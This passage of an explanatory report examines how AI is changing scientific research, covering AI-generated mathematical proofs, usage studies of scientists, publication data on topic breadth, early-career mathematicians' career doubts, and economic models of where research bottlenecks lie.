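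Mario Krenn and colleagues used this definition in a 2022 paper, *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, to distinguish three roles for AI:

- **A computational microscope** shows people things they could not observe or calculate otherwise, such as the motion of each atom in a simulated molecule.
- **A resource of inspiration** produces surprising results or ideas, which people then interpret and extend.
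- **An agent of understanding** grasps something new for itself and can explain it to people.

Krenn's own work shows how much a program's ability to inspire scientists depends on the form of its answers. His group's early programs designed quantum experiments that usually took weeks to understand. A later program, Theseus, represented each experiment as a simplified graph, and the physicists could immediately see why one of its designs worked and extend it to a more general case. The group's software also found more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than existing ones, but after half a year of analysis the physicists still could not explain the underlying idea. They could confirm the designs by calculation, so somebody could presumably build one anyway.

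No AI system has clearly filled the third role. The 2022 paper proposed a test for it. A teacher, either a person or an AI system, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both about new situations. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher understands the theory. Krenn and Champion acknowledge that this test is too slow for large-scale use.

In mathematics, a test that is easier to run would be to weaken one assumption of a theorem and ask a model whether the conclusion still holds and, if not, which step of the proof fails. A strict limit on computing would keep the model from searching for a new proof, and Lean could check many of the answers. Avigad's account supports this approach because it treats mathematical understanding as a set of abilities that a student, a program or a whole community might have. A model that passed would have the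 ability that matters for further research, whatever its inner life was like.

### AI as the explainer

AI is already helping experts read AI proofs. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI. In messages that Aaronson published, she said she had asked Astra what one part of the construction was supposed to guarantee, and it answered by combining claims scattered across the paper. Michael Rubinstein's unfinished guide to the Riemann proof also relied on AI throughout.

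In both cases an expert asked the questions and could judge the answers. Idrissi, who uses several models to criticise one another's arguments, is less impressed by their writing, because they spend paragraphs on elementary details and hide the main point in a turn of phrase. Krenn and Champion want developers to build a "Teacher AI" that draws diagrams, sets exercises and tracks what its students have learned, but in early 2026 they had seen no practical work on one for science.

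A fluent explanation can also leave readers thinking they know more than they do. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned of three illusions. Scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand something. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also believe an AI tool is neutral when it reflects the views of its developers and those in its data. Messeri and Crockett feared a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less", and they doubted that better models alone would prevent it.

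The best evidence since then on the first illusion comes from students. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI, and they did not realise they had learned less. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. So the illusion is real, but the design of the tool affects it more than Messeri and Crockett's warning suggests.

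The same experiment would be worth running on research mathematicians, even though they are more used to testing their own understanding than high-school students are. After reading an AI-written guide to a proof, they could try to adapt the argument to a new case without AI.

### Words and consequences

Much of the dispute over "proof" is about wording. If De Toffoli and Duede agreed to call the Riemann code a "certificate" and keep "proof" for something readable, mathematicians could still use Schoenfeld's bound, and Rubinstein would still have a guide to finish. But the label does affect who gets credit and money. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, but only if the solution is published and mathematicians generally accept it after at least two years. Mathematicians who refused to call the code a proof could therefore block the prize.

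Other parts of the disagreement, most clearly the detection of errors, would matter whatever anyone called the code. Thurston observed that people are bad at checking formal correctness but good at sensing where an argument is weak. For a theorem with a complete Lean proof, that skill now adds little beyond checking the statement. For the October results that had only a written proof, it was the main protection against mistakes. It can fail, though. Alfred Kempe published a readable proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the gap.

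Kempe's mistake also shows why understanding a proof matters for reusing its ideas. Heawood understood the false proof well enough to see which part still held, and used that part to prove that five colours are always enough. Appel and Haken used the same idea, now called a Kempe chain, in their 1976 proof, almost a century after Kempe's. A correct proof that nobody understands can support the theorems that cite it, but it can't give people a new technique until someone, or some AI system, extracts one.

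Understanding also affects the choice of the next question. The yes-or-no answer to Aaronson and Kuperberg's problem ended one line of work, but a reader needs the argument to see how to construct the helpful classical function efficiently. Aaronson says the paper does not give such a construction. Braverman argues that only people can decide which questions matter to them. That is true almost by definition, but it leaves open whether people who don't understand the latest results can decide well.

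## How scientists use AI, from usage records, surveys and publication data

Most working scientists still choose their own research questions, though many now ask AI for suggestions. In autumn 2026 three AI companies published studies of what scientists do with their models. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Shan and Chatterji work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Liao, of the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid contractor for the company.

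### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

The scientists belonged to a programme that gives academic researchers free access to OpenAI's best models. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), the company received more than 13,000 applications in the first round and allocated the first 10,000 places by lottery. The lottery kept OpenAI from picking the most promising users, but everyone in the sample had applied for more access to AI, so scientists in general may use it less. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) describes an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists in early 2026, in which more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

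EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) puts the total at 580,186 messages between 20 August and 22 September, or about nine a day from each scientist. To protect the scientists' privacy, nobody read the messages. A program sorted them by research activity, and the researchers saw only its labels. Critics in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, point out that nobody could therefore check the labels by hand. If the program tended to label requests to fix an argument as writing, for example, the results would overstate how much of the work was writing.

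Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages about science, and writing and communication another 26.9%. Writing ranked first in OpenAI's earlier report on scientists, which Axios covered in January in *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026).

About 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, counting anyone who sent at least three such messages. According to *科学家拿AI干什么？OpenAI新报告揭秘* (孙, 2026), scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in 36% of the messages about ideas, gave it a specific question to work on in 35%, and asked it to propose something to investigate in 23%. They mostly asked for proposals while exploring a general direction, and usually supplied the question themselves once they were developing a specific one. Liao acknowledges that nobody yet knows how many of the AI's ideas end up in published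 papers.

On average, scientists followed up on 31.8% of their requests to ChatGPT. A request counted as followed up if the next message about a scientific task, in the same conversation and within seven days, asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. The rate was 38% for writing and 34% for research software. Within the same type of task, scientists followed up more often when the request needed more expertise.

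Follow-up messages are only a rough measure of how carefully scientists check AI's work. A chemist may run the code or look up a cited paper without sending another message, or may send one only to ask for a shorter abstract. In a survey of participants, 45.4% named the time spent checking and correcting answers as a difficulty, making it the most commonly named one.

More than a quarter of the scientists also used ChatGPT to assess other people's manuscripts, Xu reports. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, finds this somewhat worrying because many journals restrict or forbid AI use in peer review.

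### Requests for AI to work alone

In the late summer of 2026, scientists in the programme asked ChatGPT to carry out a whole research project by itself in only about one message in 250. This doesn't show that AI would have failed if they had asked more often.

Message counts are a poor measure of delegated work, because a scientist might send twenty messages about one paragraph but only one to start an agent on a task that can take hours. Most of OpenAI's October results in mathematics came from one prompt each. The model that produced them was unreleased, so nobody in the sample could have used it.

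Usage records also don't show why scientists give some tasks to AI and keep others. A biologist might interpret her data herself because the model is bad at it, because she doesn't trust the model, because her name will be on the paper, or because she enjoys that part of the job, and the records would look the same in each case. Records of scientists' conversations with AI also can't show what AI does when no scientist is involved.

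### How much time scientists think they save

Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the participants, who estimated that the same work, done equally well, would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The estimate was highest for writing research software, at 2.83 times, and lowest for research administration, at 1.35.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google or Google DeepMind, found a smaller saving. It draws on 15 million interactions with the Gemini model and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, the same work would take about 1.2 times as long without AI. A ratio of 1.9 would mean saving 36 hours. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and the figure of 1.9 is an average over eight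 kinds of work that may take up very different amounts of a scientist's week.

Both figures are also guesses. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told reporters that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it. A better test would be to give similar tasks to scientists with and without AI and time them.

Of the scientists surveyed, 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, and this figure got the most attention. They were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and about 72% expected AI to bring it forward by at least three years. Of the reasons they gave, 52% were about finishing tasks faster and only 23% were about finding better questions. These are forecasts by people who had applied to use the product. They may be right, but they aren't evidence that discovery has sped up.

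The scientists thought they needed more than AI. When asked what limited their work, 51.8% chose a lack of time or staff, 43.8% a lack of money, and 25.5% difficulty in validating or reproducing results. Scientists in the Google survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

### AI use and the range of topics

Publication records cover far more scientists than the companies' studies, over a much longer period. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI. On expert-labelled papers, it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. It identified 310,957 AI papers,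 or 0.75% of the total.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for the others. The advantages in output and citations remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers. But ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may adopt any new method sooner, and the researchers say they can't fully establish that AI caused the difference.

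To measure the range of topics, they used a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took equal samples of AI papers and other papers and calculated what they call the *knowledge extent* of each sample:

KE = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i* and *c* is the average position of the sample, so the extent is the distance from *c* to the furthest paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was also smaller for AI papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields.

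The measure depends heavily on outliers. If four papers lay on a line at 0, 2, 4 and 10, their average would be 4 and their extent 6. Without the last paper, both would be 2. But Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 samples in each field, and AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure that doesn't depend on the furthest paper, so the difference is probably real. Part of it could come from shared vocabulary, since papers that all mention neural networks will look somewhat alike whatever they are about. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would help settle this.

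A bigger problem is that the study concludes that AI shrinks the range of topics science covers, which a comparison between two groups of papers can't show. A narrow group of papers can add to a field without replacing other work. The range would shrink only if scientists had left other topics to work on ones that suit AI. That is plausible, because AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and the career rewards were large. Scientists in Google's survey also reported favouring safer questions.

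*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), by contrast, found signs of greater originality in papers that used AI. These papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top 10% for unusual combinations of existing knowledge, and 5 percentage points more likely to introduce new terms. Both studies could be right, since scientists might combine ideas in new ways while working on a smaller set of problems.

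Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier paper cited one another 22% less often when the earlier paper used AI. They describe the result as "lonely crowds" of scientists who work on the same popular topic but take little notice of each other. That would be a bad sign, because scientists are supposed to check and extend each other's findings. But the gap could also arise because AI papers are cited by people working on different problems. Two biologists who use AlphaFold on unrelated proteins, for example, will both cite it and have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, the papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers.

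Most of the AI in this study was older than the systems that produced the proofs of 2026. The most common methods included support vector machines, a 1990s technique for sorting data into classes. The researchers call their results for language models preliminary, and they left out mathematics and computer science. They also couldn't detect AI use that authors didn't mention, so they would usually have counted a physicist who wrote half a paper with ChatGPT as not using AI. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, says most journals require authors to declare their use of AI but few authors do.

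### Who will train as an interpreter

Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the difference in senior scientists was much smaller. If AI is replacing junior scientists, laboratories are training fewer people for each paper they publish, even though those who remain are promoted sooner. Junior scientists are the people who would later have the expertise to interpret AI's findings.

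In mathematics, the students themselves are having doubts. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They had planned only a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reproduces the main question, which asked whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math" had increased or decreased "over the last couple of months".

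| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Almost everyone answered before 6 October, so most responses predate OpenAI's mass release, and all predate the Riemann proof. The question also didn't measure how much anyone's chances had changed, so a student who went from 95% to 90% gave the same answer as one who went from 80% to 10%. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% had considered changing their plans but only 8% had decided to. Participation was voluntary, and worried students may have been more likely to respond.

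The survey's respondents may also use AI heavily without approving of it. About 17% of them paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, and DeepTech attributes such spending mainly to fear of falling behind.

Senior mathematicians have suggested that AI could prove theorems while people interpret the proofs, digesting and explaining them. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave the field if research came to consist only of that. Most had chosen mathematics to understand a subject deeply or to create and appreciate beauty, and solving problems came third. Explaining AI proofs would seem to offer plenty of understanding, so they may object mainly to losing the creative part or to having no choice. Some had already done a little of this work, checking AI proofs that professors sent them.

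Training may be suffering as well. Some students said that their supervisors responded to questions by telling them to ask the AI. Others had stopped talking about unfinished work. In one case, a visitor agreed to work on a group's problem without AI, then emailed the group a complete AI-generated proof a few days later. The cooperation Polanyi described in his jigsaw puzzle analogy depends on people being willing to show one another their partial work.

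*Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine shortly after major changes to US science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than had felt that way six months earlier. Intentions to stay can evidently fall quickly for reasons unrelated to AI, but neither survey followed people to see who left.

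Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, are more hopeful. They expect mathematicians to interpret and connect what AI produces, and they want departments to judge candidates by their talks, discussions and mentoring as well as their papers. Those criteria would favour good interpreters, but the jobs also need funding. One respondent to the survey compared the $40,000 annual cost of employing a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 of AI credit for a professor. AI may eventually explain results too, and mathematics could then need fewer people. Until then, the work will fall mostly to students who are now deciding whether to stay in the field.

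## Models of where research slows down when AI speeds up one part

If AI finds results much faster but people check, explain and apply them at the old speed, research as a whole will speed up much less than discovery. A simple formula shows how much less, and economists have built more detailed models on the same idea.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work on a project *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

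1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to predict how much one faster component will speed up a whole system. For example, a research project might take ten years, four to find a result and six to check, explain and apply it. If AI does the first part 100 times as fast, the four years shrink to about two weeks, but the project still takes just over six years, which is only 1.7 times as fast as before.

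| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real science.

The formula assumes that the later steps take as long as before, but AI could shorten or lengthen them. If AI also made those steps five times as fast, the ten-year project would take about 15 months. If AI's results were so hard to check and explain that the later steps took twice as long, the project would take 12 years, longer than without AI. So in this example, AI's effect on the later steps matters much more than whether it makes discovery 100 or 1,000 times as fast.

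### How much one slow task holds back the rest

The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much progress a fixed research budget can buy. The model divides research into many tasks, some for people and some for machines, which include microscopes as well as AI. If *r* is the output of each task, total output is

(average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ describes how badly a slow task holds back the others. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and a machine raises one of them to a million. With θ = 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and total output rises to about 500,000. With θ = −1, it is a harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and total output rises only to just under 2.

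Jones mostly uses θ = −1 and assumes that machines account for a third of research spending. If the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. The plain formula gives only 1.5 for a share of one third. The rest of the gain comes from moving the money once spent on machines to the slow human tasks, which pays for 1.5 times as much work on them, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

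Taking over more of the human tasks has a much larger effect. Jones's formula gives these upper limits for machines that are infinitely good at everything they do:

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

The evidence for θ = −1 is reasonable but indirect. Ahmadpoor and Jones earlier estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1, but they compared teams with different people, not different machines. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

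Moving money to the slow tasks helps only if money can speed them up. A laboratory can hire more technicians, but it can't pay to find out sooner whether a patient will be alive in five years, so the plain formula may be a better guide to clinical trials. Jones expects AI's effect to differ greatly between fields. It could be enormous in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest in drug development and particle physics. The proofs of 2026 fit the prediction for mathematics.

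### Better candidates and more testing

AI can also reduce later work by making better suggestions. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, modelled a search in which AI predicts which candidates, such as possible drugs, are worth testing. Good predictions shorten the search, but the economists warned that the gains might not appear without large investment in testing capacity.

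Their 2026 chapter, also called *AI in Science*, divides research into four stages and multiplies the productivity of each:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α stands for asking questions, β for having ideas, γ for designing candidates and δ for testing them. Specifically, γ is the chance that a candidate passes its test, and δ is how many tests a scientist can do in a given time. If AI raised γ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a team would need about 10 tests for each success instead of 1,000.

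The model multiplies the four numbers, so a tenfold improvement in one stage makes the total ten times as large, however slow the other stages are. It has no ceiling like the one in Jones's model. But the economists assume that a team always has enough scientists to run its tests, which removes the most obvious bottleneck. They also assume that human judgement will remain indispensable, so the model can't be evidence that it will.

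The experience with AlphaFold suggests that demand for people can grow at the next stage of research. The chapter cites a study by Cavalli that found specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret the program's predictions. Other findings need manufacturing capacity more than testing, as penicillin did.

The chapter also reports a model of the whole economy by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which slow tasks hold back fast ones. Automation eventually speeds up growth, but output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40.

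### When checking can't keep up

Journals are already short of reviewers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures from Elsevier, a large publisher, whose submissions rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In one major submission system, scientists accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, reports that careful human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive.

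In Achim's model, editors treat an ambitious paper as a sign of a good researcher, because weaker researchers find such papers hard to write. AI makes these papers easy to imitate. Editors then direct more of reviewers' attention to weak work, and reviewers, who volunteer because they hope to contribute to science, offer less of their time. Beyond a certain point, making papers easier to write stops increasing verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if editors choose the best possible policy. This result depends on editors being unable to see a paper's quality directly. If they could, easier writing would do no harm in the model and could help.

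*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. They choose based on the author's reputation, meaning the probability that the author's papers are correct. Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct paper and loses 2 from using a wrong one. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 0.2, readers check authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9, ignore those below and trust those above. If a large increase in papers raises that loss to 0.6, they check only authors between 0.6 and 0.7. More authors are then either ignored or trusted without checking, so unknown authors lose their readers and mistakes by famous ones can go uncaught.

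AI can reverse this. Kuhle shows that readers will check a wider range of authors if AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper by a larger proportion than the effort needed to write one. The effort of checking relative to producing also matters without human readers. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, finds that when checking a candidate takes far more effort than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates a system can check.

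In mathematics, the work needed to check a proof has fallen very quickly. Within about two months, AI agents cut the time they needed to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to one ninth of what it had been. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes how each new reader of an ordinary paper has to work through the argument again to check it, and a formal proof avoids this problem. But Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, does not reduce the work of explaining them, and few other sciences have anything like it.

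A shortage of checking doesn't necessarily slow research down, because people may use results without checking them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that falling automation costs create pressure to use unchecked results and let hidden risks build up. Research could then appear to speed up while a growing share of it was wrong.

### Whether more papers mean more progress

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that science had this kind of problem before AI. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they review, progress was constant or slowing. In 1970, for example, about 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize had been published in the previous 20 years. By 2015 the figure was about 50%.

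Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the growth in papers may be part of the reason scientific progress has slowed. Scientists can read only so much, so when papers multiply they concentrate on the ones that are already famous, and new ideas get overlooked. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which encourages safe projects. Kapoor and Narayanan compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They also think AI will add errors, since mistakes in the use of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

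The weak point in Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is how they measure progress. The fall in recent Nobel-winning work could mean that great discoveries have become rarer or that committees take longer to recognise them. They also use a measure based on whether later papers stop citing a paper's predecessors, which does not count AlphaFold as disruptive. They acknowledge these problems and are more confident that progress per paper has fallen than that total progress has.

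The essay was also about the AI of mid-2025, which had not yet settled any famous conjectures. It recommended building tools to find errors rather than to write more papers. AI has since found some errors, including in the published proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* looks for the toll booth in the way scientists organise their work. It describes four barriers:

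1. The people who use AI in science do not work together well. Machine-learning researchers want accurate predictions, while biologists want to know which interactions cause an effect, and stories about "AI scientists" hide the work of those who prepared the data.
2. Researchers choose narrow applications over problems that hold back many fields, such as simulating rare events, which matter for both protein folding and extreme weather.
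3. Laboratories keep data in incompatible formats, and nobody gets promoted for tidying them up.
4. A few rich institutions have most of the computing power and other infrastructure.

AI agents could do much of the tedious conversion in the third barrier, but they can't make a laboratory share data it wants to keep to itself, or decide who gets the computers. The four barriers therefore affect both how much of science AI can speed up (the *p* in the formula) and how fast the remaining work goes.

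### Knowing why and knowing how

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, argues that periods of invention last when people who know why something works are in regular contact with people who know how to do it. Scientists tend to have the first kind of knowledge, and engineers and craftspeople the second. Earlier bursts of invention faded, but in the eighteenth century, societies, encyclopedias and letters brought the two groups into regular contact. The potter Josiah Wedgwood, for instance, corresponded with chemists about glazes. Theory improved techniques, problems with techniques gave theorists new questions, and progress sustained itself.

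In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, Walker applies this account to AI. AI makes it much easier for a battery engineer to use chemistry that she never studied, but that doesn't get her unexpected results back to the chemists. In 2020, engineers at Toyota found that solid battery materials were failing because pores formed at an internal boundary, which existing models had not predicted. Researchers at Vanderbilt University revised the theory, which gave engineers better guidelines. Companies usually keep their failures secret, but this exchange happened because Toyota, the university and a national laboratory had set up a joint project.

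Walker thinks automated tools could make the problem worse. An engineer who doesn't know the science behind a prediction can't easily tell whether it failed because of a faulty sensor or because of something new to science. The essay proposes a reporting system like the one doctors use for unexpected reactions to drugs, and ways to learn from private data without publishing it. Ten drug companies have already improved their prediction models by training on 2.6 billion confidential data points without showing them to one another.

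The argument is strongest for sciences that depend on unpublished observations. It applies less to mathematics, where an AI system can test an idea without factory data. It also doesn't require people to make the observations or to use them, because an AI agent running a battery factory could report surprises to an agent working on theory, if the owners allowed it.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei expects AI to speed up many of the later steps too. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he forecasts that AI could fit up to a century of biological progress into a decade, about a tenfold speed-up. He imagines AI that can "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do".

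As Walker reports, Amodei accepts in his essay that experiments take time, data are scarce and regulation causes delay. His main reason for optimism is that much of biology's progress came from a very small number of discoveries, often tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. AI could find such tools perhaps ten times as often, and each one would make many later experiments faster. This is a good reply to the plain formula, which treats the speed of the later steps as fixed.

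By that formula, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work. In Jones's model with θ = −1, AI would need to take over slightly more than half of today's human tasks and do them extremely well. The lower figure applies only if money can speed up the remaining tasks.

In February 2026 Amodei was 90% confident that AI able to work like a "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years. He attributed half of his remaining doubt to possible disruptions, such as a geopolitical crisis, and half to uncertainty about whether skills learned on easily checked tasks would carry over to tasks that are hard to check.

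Events since 2024 support the forecast most clearly in mathematics, a field it wasn't about. AI now helps to find, check and explain proofs, although mathematicians have a backlog of unread ones. In biology, AI has sped up the search for drug candidates, but candidates such as rentosertib must still go through long trials. The forecast covers the period after AI much more capable than the models of 2024 arrives, so it is too early to say that the forecast has failed.

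### The measurement that would decide

The most useful measurement would be the number of sound findings that other groups put to use each year, compared with the number produced. Researchers could randomly sample findings from before and after AI became common in a field. For each finding, they would record when independent researchers confirmed it, when a usable explanation appeared, when another group first used it, and how many hours of expert work each step took.

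Suppose a field used to produce 100 findings a year, and other groups used 50 of them within five years. AI then raises production to 1,000. If the later steps are the bottleneck, the number used within five years might rise only to 60 or 80, and the typical wait before a finding is used would grow. If Amodei is right that AI relieves that bottleneck, the number should rise towards 500, and the wait should shrink.

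The samples must be random because famous results attract readers even in crowded fields. A citation alone would not count as use, but use by an AI agent would count if it led to a new result, treatment or product that held up. The researchers would also have to recheck some findings themselves, because otherwise a field that had stopped checking would appear to have sped up.

Kuhle's condition could give an earlier indication, because it depends only on the cost of producing a paper and the attention needed to check it. Jones suggests experiments to measure θ directly by varying the help researchers get with each task and seeing how much more they achieve. Mathematicians could collect useful data within a year or two, but five years may be too short to see whether anyone has benefited from a drug.
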